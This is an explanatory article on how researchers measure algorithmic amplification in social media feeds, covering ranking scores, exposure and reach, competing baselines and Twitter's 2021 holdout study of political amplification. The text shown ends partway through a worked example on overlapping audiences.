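# Measuring algorithmic amplification: baselines, sock-puppet audits and access to platform data

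## How ranked feeds work and what amplification means

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that a platform's ranking software gives some posts, compared with what those posts would get if the feed were arranged another way. Researchers, campaigners and lawmakers use the term mostly about political content, misinformation and extremist material on social media. EU DisinfoLab, in *Mapping algorithmic amplification* (2025), collected views from academics, civil society groups and platforms and found no standard definition of the term.

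A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening Facebook, TikTok or X. A chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. A ranked feed uses a system that selects and orders posts by predicting what the user will respond to. Twitter, now X, used a chronological feed until 2016. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023, Knight First Amendment Institute) describes a general shift over two decades from feeds built on subscriptions, to feeds in which users also pass on one another's posts, to feeds like TikTok's, where software does most of the choosing. People who post have lost some control over their audience as a result, and they have reason to ask what the software does with their posts.

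### One refresh of a feed

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the For You feed is built in the version of the software that X published in 2025. When a user refreshes the feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest, called out-of-network posts, come from accounts the user does not follow, and the software finds them through models of users' interests and past interactions.

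Platforms need this gathering step because scoring every post for every user would take too much computation. A fairly crude method that takes little computation cuts the pool down, and a more computationally intensive model scores what remains. Lum and Lazovich (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, stress the importance of the first step, because a post that never enters the pool cannot appear in the feed, however high the later model would have scored it.

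Filters then remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. In its description of a newer version of the code, X (2026) also lists posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted among those removed.

Next, a model predicts engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as a like, a reply, a repost or a long viewing time. For each candidate post, it estimates the chance that the user will react in each of several ways. X's description lists fifteen, four of which are signs of dislike: marking a post as uninteresting, blocking its author, muting its author, and reporting the post or its author. The model learns from records of past behaviour, roughly by working out how similar users reacted to similar posts. Its predictions are good enough to be useful across millions of users but poor for any one person. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage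 with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%.

The software then combines the predictions into one score. Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, which was written testimony for a US Senate subcommittee, gives the usual form, in which P stands for a predicted probability and w for a weight:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + … + w(hide) × P(hide)

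A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a hide −50. Post A has a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.2% chance of a hide, so its score is 0.04 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.04. Post B has chances of 6%, 0.2% and 0.05%, so it scores 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.025 = 0.055 and ranks first. If the company changes the weight of a hide from −50 to −20, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.07, so the order flips even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same.

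Companies set the weights partly by managers' judgement and partly through A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users different weights and compare the results. What they compare is usually something broader than likes, such as how often people return, what they answer in surveys or how much revenue they bring in. Engagement stands in for those goals because the software can observe it post by post. Platforms change the weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

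After scoring posts, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one person does not fill the screen. Bekavac and Mayer traced a single reply. The default settings in the code multiplied its score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow its author, and by 0.75 again because it was a reply, which left 56% of the original score (X can override these defaults in the running system). Further filters remove spam, gore and similar content. The software then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and account suggestions and displays them.

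The user scrolls through part of the ranked feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so a user may never see a post that is ranked low. What the user does with the top posts then becomes data for the next round of predictions.

### Exposure, reach and engagement

A ranked feed produces exposure, reach and engagement, which people often confuse. Exposure is showing a post to a user, whether or not the user reacts. Reach is the number of different users who saw at least one post from a given set. Engagement is what users do in response to a post.

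A mayor publishes two posts on a platform with five users. The platform shows the first post to Ana, Ben and Carla and the second to Ana and Ben, while Dario and Eva see neither. The posts therefore have five exposures in total and a reach of three users. Ben likes both posts and Ana replies to one, which makes three engagements. Carla does not engage but still counts toward the reach.

Measuring amplification also requires a rule for when a post counts as shown. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Twitter's researchers Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) counted a tweet once half of it had been visible on the user's device for half a second. A stricter rule would give lower counts from the same scrolling.

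Like counts cannot prove amplification, though people often cite them as proof because everyone can see them. Suppose a ranked feed shows a popular post to 10,000 people, 900 of whom like it, while a chronological feed for the same user base would have shown it to 12,000. Ranking has reduced the post's reach by 17%. Suppose another post gets ten likes from 2,000 viewers, and a chronological feed would have shown it to 500. Ranking has quadrupled this post's reach, even though it has far fewer likes than the first.

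Likes can help cause amplification, because they raise a post's predicted chance of getting more likes. They also result from amplification, because people mostly like posts they have seen. A post can spread across a whole platform without ranking if its author's followers repost it and their own followers do the same. Twitter had viral posts while its feed was still chronological.

### Amplification as a comparison

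*What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) reviewed proposed definitions and found three ideas behind them. The first is that a platform amplifies a post if more people see it than would have seen it under a different design. The second is that amplification means distribution, so anything a platform shows counts as amplified. The third is that amplified posts are those that users did not ask for or whose presence they cannot explain. The second definition leaves nothing to measure except exposure. The third reflects a reasonable concern about users' control over their feeds, but users may lack control even when a feed gives a post no additional exposure.

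The first meaning is the one that can become a measurement, and it is the sense used from here on. It is also close to the definition in Eckles's testimony, which Lum and Lazovich adapted: content is amplified to the extent that it gets greater reach than some baseline algorithm would have given it. The baseline is the feed or rate of exposure with which one compares the ranked feed. A chronological feed is the usual choice, though not the only one and not a neutral one. The amplification ratio is then:

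amplification ratio = (exposure rate under the ranked feed ÷ exposure rate under the baseline) − 1

Suppose 40,000 users have a ranked feed and 10,000 have a chronological one. On a given day, 6,000 people in the ranked group and 1,000 in the chronological group see at least one post from a certain party. The rates are 15% and 10%, so amplification is 15 ÷ 10 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. Users with the ranked feed were 50% more likely to see any of the party's posts. The calculation uses rates because the raw counts mostly reflect the sizes of the groups. Amplification of 0% means no difference, 100% means double the exposure and −50% means half. Some authors leave out the subtraction and would report the same result as 1.5.

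This example used reach, but counting every display can give a different result. If the 6,000 people saw two of the party's posts each, the ranked group had 12,000 displays, or 0.3 per user. If the 1,000 people saw three each, the baseline group had 3,000 displays, which is also 0.3 per user. The amplification ratio is 50% by reach and 0% by displays. Both figures are correct, because the ranked feed spread the same exposure per user across a larger share of its group. Anyone who quotes a ratio therefore has to say which count it uses. Huszár and colleagues used reach, while Lum and Lazovich's definition uses individual views.

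The ratio also doesn't show how many people saw the posts. It is 300% if eight people saw a set of posts that only two would otherwise have seen. If nobody in the baseline group saw the posts, the ratio is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### Whether, why and with what effect

If a careful study finds a ratio of 50% for one party and 20% for its rival, three disputes usually follow.

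The ratio shows only whether the ranked feed contains more of the first party's posts than the baseline does, and by a wider margin than for the rival.

Measuring how much more a ranked feed amplifies one party than another does not explain the difference. The platform may give replies a high weight, and the more amplified party's supporters may reply a great deal. That party may also post more video, or post when few of its followers are online, so that its posts appear far down a chronological feed but higher in a ranked one. When Twitter published its own study in 2021, it said that it had identified what was happening, but that establishing why was much harder because the pattern came from people and the platform together. Bekavac and Mayer likewise criticize audits that observe only a system's output for failing to establish causes. To find causes, researchers have to vary one part of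 the system while holding the others constant, or examine the parts directly.

The remaining dispute is whether the additional exposure changes what people know, believe or do. People scroll past posts, disagree with them, or already hold the view expressed. Measuring the effect requires a trial that assigns people to different feeds. Eckles describes one from before the 2012 US presidential election, in which Facebook randomly assigned over a million Americans to a feed that ranked "hard news" higher. A preliminary analysis found that this feed increased political knowledge and turnout and changed policy preferences. The trial is evidence that ranking can affect people, but it provides little evidence about amplification relative to a chronological feed, because the comparison group had Facebook's ordinary ranking.

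The measured effect of ranking can change over time because people change whom they follow in response to what they see. Eckles gives the example of a relative who posts a lot about politics that you dislike. A ranked feed may show you a few of the political posts and most of the ones about family and fishing. A chronological feed would show you everything until you unfollowed the relative, after which you would see no politics from them. A comparison made on the first day could therefore find that ranking reduces the political posts you see from this relative, while one made after three months could find that it increases them.

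### Amplification, bias and intent

A high ratio is not by itself evidence of bias, if bias means that part of the system favours or disfavours a group without justification. Posts about a flood may get far more exposure in a ranked feed because people nearby want to read them. Bias can also exist when the ratio is near zero. For example, if the software that suggests accounts to follow has favoured certain people for years, the followers they gained now increase their exposure in the chronological feed as well as the ranked one.

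A ratio also does not reveal intent. Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, notes that many conservatives believed Twitter was restricting their reach under its earlier management, and that critics have since accused Elon Musk of increasing his own reach and that of his allies. These are claims about what someone decided, so evidence for them would be an instruction, a special rule in the code or an internal document. In an interview with EU DisinfoLab, Oliver Marsch of the research group AlgorithmWatch similarly distinguishes between visibility that follows from a system's ordinary logic and visibility out of proportion to what one would expect, which a deliberate boost might explain.

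Twitter proposed its own test, under which amplification is a problem if preferential treatment comes from how the company built the algorithm rather than how people interact with it. The test is hard to apply because the two causes can act together. For example, if engineers build the algorithm to favor posts that get replies, and users reply to posts that anger them, those posts will rise in the feed even if neither group wanted that.

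The comparison may not be needed for some content. Lum and Lazovich argue that any exposure to plainly harmful material is unwelcome, whether or not ranking increased it. Platforms can then track how much of it people see. Some already do this with a "violative view rate", the estimated percentage of all views that go to content breaking the platform's own rules.

### What a measurement needs

Any measurement of amplification needs a set of posts, a population of users, a record of exposure and a baseline. Platforms can usually obtain all four, but outsiders can obtain only some of them, some of the time. Most methods in this field are ways to make up for what outsiders lack.

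The set of posts is easiest to assemble when it is defined by who wrote them. Anyone can list the accounts of a parliament's members, although collecting everything they post may require the platform's cooperation. A category such as health misinformation is much harder because someone has to decide whether each post belongs. Stray and colleagues point out that a full measurement would require classifying everything on the platform.

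To measure amplification across a population, a platform can draw a random sample of its users. Outside researchers recruit volunteers, who may differ from other users, or run their own accounts, which no real person uses.

Outsiders' data is weakest on exposure, meaning which posts each user was shown. Platforms log this, but outsiders see public counts of likes and, on some services, views, without learning who the viewers were or which feed they were using. Volunteers can hand over records of their own feeds. Twitter offered other researchers aggregated figures from its 2021 study but withheld the underlying records, saying that sharing them without compromising users' privacy would be extremely difficult.

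Only the platform can create a baseline by keeping a random group of its users off ranking for years. An outsider can switch an account between feeds where the service offers the choice, or ask volunteers to do so. The EU's Digital Services Act helps a little by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. Where no alternative feed exists, someone has to simulate one. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a report for the British regulator Ofcom, found that even among the companies, only the largest are likely to have the staff and data for the more demanding experiments.

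## Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline changes the amplification ratio even when the ranked feed stays the same. Suppose a user, Marta, follows 50 accounts that published 200 posts today, half of them about politics. At nine in the evening she reads ten posts in her ranked feed, four of them political. Only two of the ten newest posts from the accounts she follows are political, because her sports accounts are busy posting about a football match. Across the whole platform, 10% of the day's posts are political.

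| Baseline | Political posts in ten | Amplification of political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten newest posts from followed accounts | 2 | 4 ÷ 2 − 1 = +100% |
| Random draw from followed accounts' posts that day | 5 on average | 4 ÷ 5 − 1 = −20% |
| Random draw from all posts on the platform that day | 1 on average | 4 ÷ 1 − 1 = +300% |

Depending on the baseline, ranking has doubled the political posts Marta sees, cut them by a fifth or quadrupled them. All three calculations are correct and consistent with one another. The political share of posts from Marta's accounts is five times the share on the platform, and the political share of her ranked feed is 0.8 times the share among her accounts. Multiplying 5 by 0.8 gives 4, which is the +300% in the last row. The whole increase comes from the accounts Marta follows, which reflect her interest in politics, so it is a mistake to quote it as the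 effect of ranking.

### The chronological feed

A researcher builds a chronological baseline by collecting posts from the accounts a user follows and sorting them newest first. This baseline shows what the user would see if someone turned off ranking today and changed nothing else. On platforms that offer both ranked and chronological feeds, users can make that switch themselves, so the result has practical meaning.

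A chronological feed is easiest to build on services organised around following, such as Twitter and Instagram. On Facebook, as Stray and colleagues noted in a 2022 essay, someone has to decide whether to include posts from groups the user has joined, or posts that friends have commented on. They considered a newest-first list of everything on YouTube, Spotify or Google News essentially useless. Someone also has to decide whether to include reposts. Early Facebook and Twitter had no repost function, but Narayanan notes that what people now call a chronological feed usually includes reposts from followed accounts. If the baseline includes them, a stranger's political post can enter Marta's ten whenever someone she follows reposts it.

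Sorting by time is itself an algorithm, as Eckles told the Senate subcommittee, and it favours accounts that post often. An account that posts 20 times a day gets 20 times as many places as one that posts once, whether or not its followers want the extra posts. Measured amplification also depends on the time of day. Marta's accounts published 100 political posts today, but a chronological feed would show her only two of them in the evening because most came out earlier. If eight of the ten newest posts at noon were political, the same ranked feed would have shown amplification of −50% then and +100% in the evening.

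Ranked feeds often deliberately keep frequent posters from filling the screen, as X's does. For that reason alone, a prolific account can show negative amplification against a chronological baseline. A chronological feed also has no defence against spam, according to Stray and colleagues, and can contain more "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules. CEPA's *Regulating Facebook’s Algorithms* warns that requiring chronological feeds would solve some problems of engagement ranking and create others.

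The result also depends on the number of posts counted. If Marta scrolled through all 200 posts from her accounts, half of her chronological feed would be political. If her ranked feed stayed 40% political over 200 posts, the measured amplification would be −20%, the same as against the random draw.

Out-of-network posts get no exposure in a chronological feed unless a followed account reposts them. If three of Marta's four political posts came from accounts she does not follow, the ratio for those three is undefined because the baseline exposure is zero. Across many users the baseline is seldom zero, since most authors have some followers, but it can be tiny. If a chronological feed would show a post to all 50 of its author's followers and the ranked feed shows it to 5,000 people, the ratio is 5,000 ÷ 50 − 1 = 99, or +9,900%, which mostly reflects the author's small following. A researcher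 can avoid such figures by calculating the ratio for followed accounts only and reporting the out-of-network share of the feed separately. But the ratio then excludes the posts over which the software has most control.

### Random draws

Drawing posts at random from followed accounts removes the effect of posting time. The researcher collects everything those accounts published in a given period, draws ten posts at random, and repeats the draw many times to get an average. Comparing the ranked feed with that average shows whether ranking favours political posts among those from accounts Marta follows. The difference is −20%, so ranking slightly disfavours them.

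Repeating the draw matters because single draws vary. When half the posts are political, a draw of ten contains exactly five political posts only about a quarter of the time. When 10% are political, as on Marta's platform, about 35% of draws contain none, and a ratio based on one of those draws would be undefined.

This baseline still favors frequent posters because every post has the same chance of selection. Suppose Marta's political posts all come from 15 of her 50 accounts, which post about little else and post more than the others. If the researcher instead drew an account at random and then one of its posts, three in ten posts would be political, and amplification would be +33%. The researcher also has to choose the period to draw from, since a draw from the last hour would be close to the chronological feed. Nobody uses the random draw as a feed, so it gives no evidence of how people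 would behave if they did.

Comparing Marta's feed with a random draw from the whole platform shows how far it departs from what people are publishing. The draw gives out-of-network posts a baseline above zero, so it can be used to measure recommendations from strangers. But it also counts Marta's own choices as amplification, as in the +300% result. On a global service, many of the posts would be in languages she cannot read, and almost any feed that suited her would differ greatly from the draw. A researcher also needs a representative sample of everything on the platform, which is harder to get than the posts of 50 accounts.

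### Popularity rankings and new accounts

A popularity ranking sorts posts by total views, likes or downloads and gives everyone the same list. Comparing a ranked feed with that list shows what personalisation changes. If three of the ten most-viewed posts on the platform today are political, Marta's amplification is +33%.

However, view counts on a ranked platform already include the exposure that ranking produced. If the software has promoted political posts all day, they will rise in the popularity list as well as in Marta's feed, and the ratio will understate the promotion. The list also leaves out most authors. Narayanan cites research in which the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of all tweet views. Authors missing from the list would have no baseline exposure, so their ratios would be undefined.

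A new account follows nobody and has no history, so its feed shows what the platform recommends before learning about the user. Narayanan writes that platforms know little about a user at that stage except demographic information such as language and location, and that records of behaviour soon matter more. Comparing an established account with a new one therefore isolates the effect of the user's history. The method suits sock puppets, which are accounts that researchers run, usually with software, to observe recommendations.

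A baseline taken from a new account cannot detect a boost that everyone receives. Suppose a platform doubles the score of every political post, and both the user being studied and a new account then see four political posts in ten. Measured amplification is 0%, although the company has deliberately promoted politics. The new account's feed also becomes personalized once the account has watched a few videos, so the researcher has to take the baseline reading early. New accounts in two countries may start with different feeds, so the researcher also has to match location and language.

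Stray and colleagues mention two further candidate baselines: an earlier version of the platform's own ranking and a standard textbook recommender. Another candidate is a feed ranked by what users say they want to see.

### Simulated feeds

When nobody has used the baseline feed, researchers have to construct it. *Yourfeed* (Epstein and Lin, 2022) describes a mock social media site on which researchers choose the posts and their order. The default order is random. The paper suggests comparing it with two other feeds, one ranked by shares and one by how long people look at each post. If all the feeds draw on the same set of posts, a difference between the groups of participants comes from the ordering.

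In a pilot of a mock social media site, 876 paid participants shared 7.7% of the posts they saw, compared with 32.5% in an earlier survey experiment. Such surveys usually show posts one at a time, so the site's feed layout probably brings behaviour closer to that on a real platform. But posts on the site have no authors, so it cannot reproduce a chronological feed of followed accounts.

Researchers can also infer feeds from records of engagement. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello did this for Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022 in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). They had no record of what anyone saw, only posts by politicians, parties and news outlets, which they call leaders, and other users' retweets of those posts. After they filtered for steady activity, each month's data covered 75 to 90 leaders and roughly 7,400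 to 9,400 users.

Their model divides a retweet into two steps: the user sees a post, then decides whether to pass it on. For a user u and a leader l, the expected number of retweets in a month is:

expected retweets = ν(u) × q(u,l) × p(u,l)

Here ν is the number of leaders' posts the user sees, q is the share of those posts that come from this leader, and p is the chance that the user retweets one of them after seeing it. The researchers estimate ν from how often the user retweeted in the previous month, and p from the fraction of the leader's posts that the user retweeted then. The feed enters through q:

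q(u,l) = A(l)^γ × ω(u,l) ÷ (sum of the same product over all leaders)

A is the number of posts the leader published this month, and γ sets how much frequent posting increases visibility. The weight ω represents the recommender and is high when users with similar retweeting habits gave the leader much of their attention in the previous month. The researchers choose γ and five other parameters so that the expected retweets come as close as possible to the real ones.

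Pisani and colleagues can replace the recommender with another feed by changing q. In a random feed, the weight ω is the same for every leader and γ is 1, so each leader's share of the feed equals its share of all posts. They start from this case and build the recommender on it. For the chronological feed, they keep γ at 1 and take two parameters in ω to their limits, which makes ω equal for all leaders the user retweeted in the previous month and zero for everyone else.

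Suppose Marta sees 100 posts by leaders in a month. Leader A publishes 60 posts, B publishes 20 and C publishes 120, and last month she retweeted A and B but not C. The random feed shows her 30 posts by A, 10 by B and 60 by C. The simulated chronological feed shows her 75 by A, 25 by B and none by C.

This calculation does not use the time of day. The model's "chronological feed" is in effect a random draw of posts from followed accounts over a month. It matches a real chronological feed if people open the app at times unrelated to when leaders post. In the worked example the times were related, so this method would give −20% where the real chronological feed gave +100%, even if the researchers knew exactly whom Marta followed.

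The data do not include follows, so Pisani and colleagues infer them from retweets, counting anyone who retweeted a leader's post in the preceding month as that leader's follower. This rule misses people who read an account but never retweet it, and it can count a retweet of a recommended post as a follow. Suppose Marta retweets her political accounts but only reads the others. Her inferred follows would all be political, so every post in the simulated feed would be political too, and amplification would be −60%.

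The simulation also holds constant several things that a new feed might change. Leaders post as before, and users view the same number of posts and keep the same chance of retweeting each leader. That chance is zero for any leader the user did not retweet in the previous month, so simulated users can stop retweeting a leader but never start retweeting a new one. The sample includes only leaders' tweets with at least 20 retweets or 10 quotes, so even the random feed draws on posts that had already done well. It also includes only users who retweeted at least once in every month of a year, who may not behave like occasional users.

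With these assumptions, the chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user per month. Engagement also fell in Meta's trials on Facebook and Instagram. The chronological feed also spread each user's retweets over more leaders and made the audiences of different groups of leaders overlap more.

Pisani and colleagues compared the model with a simple alternative that copies the previous month's retweets. The model came closer to the real figures in 54 of 55 months, and the exception was March 2020, when Italy's first Covid lockdown began. This is an easy test, because the model's six parameters were fitted to the same months. It also tests retweets rather than exposure. If a user rarely retweets a leader, Twitter may rarely show the user that leader's posts, or it may show them often and the user may ignore them. The model has no record of views, so it relies on an assumption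 to separate the two cases. The simulated feeds are therefore more useful for comparing possible designs than for estimating how much exposure Twitter's ranking gave anyone.

### Whether any baseline is the right one

The term "algorithmic amplification" came from public discussion, not a formal definition, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*. EU DisinfoLab attributes the continuing lack of a common definition to platforms' unwillingness to define or disclose how their systems work. More disclosure would help researchers build every baseline described above, but they would still have to choose which one to use, since Marta's example gives three answers even though it assumes complete data.

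A US bill, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, came close to naming neutral baselines. It would have made platforms liable for some of the harm that follows from their ranking, but it exempted feeds sorted by time, by user rating, alphabetically, at random, or by views or downloads. Lum and Lazovich read the exemptions as a guide to what lawmakers might consider neutral. Stray (2022), in *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, listed them on a slide and asked which was neutral. Depending on the ordering and on which posts the platform sorted, an exempt feed could show Marta one political post in ten or five.

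Narayanan argues that there is no neutral way to design social media. In a chronological feed, accounts with large audiences still gain more followers more easily, users still favour some kinds of people over others, and a post's reach still depends on luck. He also thinks that a mainstream platform could no longer offer only chronological feeds, because people follow more accounts than they can keep up with. If so, a chronological feed is a poor guess at what would exist without engagement ranking. The worked example supports him on neutrality, because nothing makes two political posts the correct number for Marta, and at noon the number would have been eight. But the +100% still accurately describes what switching feeds at nine in the evening would have changed, and that is useful even without a neutral baseline.

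In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021), Daphne Keller, a legal scholar and former Google lawyer, uses "amplification" for features that increase people's exposure to content beyond what a platform's basic hosting or transmission creates. Under this definition, Marta's baseline depends on what counts as basic hosting or transmission. If basic hosting means that posts sit on profile pages until someone looks for them, her baseline exposure might be zero, and any feed would amplify. If transmission includes delivering posts from followed accounts, the baseline is something like the chronological feed. Keller accepts that the concept is "fuzzy at the edges", and uses it for a legal argument rather than a measurement.

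Keller's legal argument would hold even if everyone agreed on a baseline. The US Supreme Court applies the same strict test to laws that burden speech because of its content as to laws that ban it. She therefore concludes that a law requiring platforms to demote certain posts would face the same constitutional problems as one requiring them to delete those posts. She also expects platforms to demote lawful posts to protect themselves.

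The example shows how much the effect of such a law would depend on the baseline. If Congress prohibited the amplification of political posts, Marta's platform would have to remove two of her four under the chronological baseline and three under the platform-wide one, but could add one under the random draw from followed accounts. Lawmakers would in effect be setting a quota for lawful political speech. Keller sees more promise in laws based on privacy or competition, and possibly in limits on viral spread that apply regardless of content, none of which requires deciding how many political posts Marta should have seen.

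Stray and colleagues also opposed using the word in law, mainly because its meaning is too ambiguous, though they allowed that courts with enough expertise and resources might still be able to rule on it. A judge who treated amplification as a comparison would need a threshold as well as a baseline. Their example was an article that reaches over 10% more people than it would have under the baseline. If a judge applied a 10% threshold to the number of political posts in Marta's feed, they would find amplification with the chronological baseline and with the platform-wide draw, but not with the draw from followed accounts. Two expert witnesses using different baselines could therefore contradict each other without either making a mistake. The essay recommended dropping the word and stating how much more reach a post had in one named system than it would have had in another.

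Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) turned that advice into a definition in *Making Amplification Measurable*. Relative algorithmic amplification is a change in distribution under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. They hold that no baseline is universally correct and recommend comparing several. They also ask researchers to state the period a result covers, because users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm. By this standard, Marta's three figures are compatible as long as each is reported with its baseline, since all three describe the same user at the same moment, but the definition does not tell a court which figure to act on.

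Lum and Lazovich propose assessing fairness without a baseline. They observe that a comparison with the chronological feed treats an account's followers as the audience that wants to hear from it, although earlier recommendations helped shape who follows whom. They would instead compare the exposure of different groups directly and track reader satisfaction separately. Someone would still have to decide how much inequality of exposure is acceptable, which is no easier than choosing a baseline.

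The decision a measurement is meant to inform often narrows the choice of baseline. If a regulator is considering whether to make the chronological feed the default, the chronological baseline is the relevant one even though it favours frequent posters, because users would get that feed. Engineers who want to know whether their ranking model favours political posts over other posts from followed accounts would do better with the random draw from those accounts, because a burst of posts during a football match could change the result from a chronological baseline.

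## Twitter's 2021 study of political amplification

Starting in 2016, Twitter kept a random 1% of its accounts on a chronological feed, which gave it a baseline that no outsider could build. Huszár and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, compared those accounts with others on the ranked feed to see whether ranking gave some parties and news outlets more exposure than others. Their study is the main source for the claim that Twitter amplified the political right. They found this effect for parties as groups, in six of seven countries, during four and a half months of 2020. They found no link between party and amplification among individual politicians, and they did not establish why the parties differed.

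### The holdout experiment

When Twitter began to rank its main feed, the home timeline, it kept a random set of users on an unranked feed so that it could compare other users with them. Twitter assigned existing accounts to this holdout group in June 2016, added new ones at random as they joined, and kept them there permanently. The comparison group was a random 4% of accounts on the ranked feed. On 5 June 2020, the holdout group contained 11,617,373 accounts and the ranked group 46,470,596. Many of these accounts were inactive, and only about 7 million of the 58 million logged in on a single day.

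The holdout group's chronological feed included retweets by followed accounts. The ranked group saw Twitter's ordinary feed of the time, in which out-of-network tweets often appeared because someone the user followed had liked them. Twitter ran the experiment to monitor and improve its ranking. Its legal and privacy teams, not an ethics board, reviewed the research use and decided that users needed no further notice.

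Twitter's apps automatically recorded a tweet as seen once half of it had been visible for 500 milliseconds, so Huszár and colleagues could not try another rule. A looser measure counts every tweet that loads on the device, including those a user scrolls past without stopping. The researchers counted only tweets seen in the home timeline, so their figures exclude any politician's tweet that someone found through search.

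For the political part of the study, the team identified 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They analysed original tweets, replies and quote tweets (retweets with a comment added), but excluded plain retweets because several legislators may retweet the same tweet. They measured exposure only within each legislator's own country, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They included only countries with at least 100,000 accounts in the holdout group and good public lists of legislators' accounts. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands had too few users, while India and Brazil lacked good lists. The team excluded Turkey because they found accounts for only 110 of its 600 members of parliament.

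The news part of the study covered only the United States. The team collected 100,575,284 tweets, from any user, that linked to 6,258,032 articles from outlets with a rating for political bias. They used the articles' web addresses to remove sports, recipes and weather and, where possible, to separate opinion pieces from news. The published paper gives two collection periods with identical counts, 1 April to 15 August in the main text and 1 March to 30 June in the methods. One is presumably an error, and Twitter's announcement gives the first.

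### How the team computed the ratio

The ranked group had four times as many accounts as the holdout group, so the team's version of the amplification ratio multiplies the holdout group's reach by four:

amplification = ((reach in the ranked group + 1) ÷ (4 × reach in the holdout group + 1) − 1) × 100%

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the ratio defined when nobody in the holdout group saw the tweets. In their preprint, Huszár and colleagues added 4 instead of 1 to the denominator. This makes almost no difference for large audiences. But if four ranked users and one holdout user see an account's tweets, which is proportionally equal reach, the published formula gives 0% amplification and the preprint's gives −37.5%.

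The four in the formula is the ratio of accounts in the two groups, not of people who opened the app that day. If ranking brings people back more often, the ranked group will have more than four times as many active users, and everyone's tweets will reach more people there. Ten per cent more active users could add about 10% to every author's reach even if ranking favoured nobody. The study's ratio therefore combines ranking's effect on what a feed contains with its effect on how much people use Twitter.

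The team calculated the ratio for each day and averaged the results. For group amplification, they treated all of a party's tweets as one set, so a user who saw tweets by five of its members counted once. For individual amplification, they calculated a separate ratio for each politician and compared the spread of these ratios between parties.

The researchers estimated the uncertainty of a party's ratio with a bootstrap, recalculating the ratio many times on random resamples of the data. For a party with 100 accounts, they would draw 100 at random, allowing repeats, take a random sample of days, and compute the ratio again. The spread of the recalculated ratios gives the standard error. If one famous member accounts for most of a party's reach, the ratio will vary widely depending on whether the draw includes that member, and the standard error will be large.

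This procedure has a technical weakness when the measure is reach. An account drawn twice adds no new readers, so each resample in effect measures a party with about 63% of its accounts. If a party's size affects its group ratio, the resampled ratios will centre on a slightly different value from the real one.

The team used a permutation test to decide whether two parties differed. The test shuffles the party labels among the politicians many times and checks how often this produces a difference as large as the real one. The team then adjusted for having compared parties in seven countries, because each added comparison raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

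### Results for parties

Every party had positive amplification, and some exceeded 200%. Research Live (2021) reported Twitter's conclusion that ranking amplified elected officials' tweets regardless of party or whether that party was in power. This describes the ratios accurately, but the ratios do not show that ranking favoured politics over other subjects. Huszár and colleagues give no figure for non-political tweets, and heavier use of the ranked feed could have raised amplification for political and non-political tweets alike. The differences between parties are more informative than the levels, because a general rise in use would affect all parties similarly unless their audiences responded differently.

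In each country, the team compared the largest mainstream party on the left with the largest on the right. In France they used the Socialists and the Republicans, since the largest group in parliament was centrist. The right-wing party had significantly higher amplification in six countries. In Germany the difference between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats was not statistically significant, so a small difference remains possible.

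The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Ranking therefore multiplied the Canadian Liberals' daily reach by 1.43 and the Canadian Conservatives' by 2.67, which is nearly twice as much. The British multiples were 2.12 for Labour and 2.76 for the Conservatives, a difference of about 30%.

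Huszár and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the calculation without leading members of the government and the opposition, including Boris Johnson, Keir Starmer and Justin Trudeau. This suggests that the results did not depend on a few accounts with huge audiences, such as those of the prime ministers, who sit in parliament in both countries. Being in government did not explain the pattern either, because amplification favoured the Conservatives in both countries, and they governed Britain but were in opposition in Canada.

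The study also tested whether engagement ranking rewards extremes, as is commonly believed. Far-left and far-right parties, such as Vox in Spain, National Rally in France, and both the Left and Alternative for Germany in Germany, generally had lower amplification than moderate parties in the same country. The sample covered only parties with seats in parliament, not extremist accounts outside it. A moderate party's most inflammatory tweets may also have been amplified more than its dull ones.

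### Why parties differed when politicians did not

Amplification varied widely among individual politicians. It reached 400% for some and fell below 0% for others, meaning that ranking reduced their reach. The team found no statistically significant association between individuals' amplification and their party in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Amplification did differ between the parties as groups in all three countries, two of which had the largest gaps.

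Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. The combined reach of two politicians is the sum of their separate reaches minus the number of people who saw both. Ranking can change that overlap as well as each politician's reach.

Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the ranked group is the same size as the holdout group, which sees a chronological feed. Every politician reaches 100 people in the holdout group and 150 in the ranked group. Party A's two politicians reach the same 100 people in the holdout group, but their audiences don't overlap in the ranked group. Party B's politicians have separate audiences in the holdout group but reach the same 150 people in the ranked group.

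| | Reach under the chronological feed | Reach under the ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four politicians | 100 | 150 | +50% |
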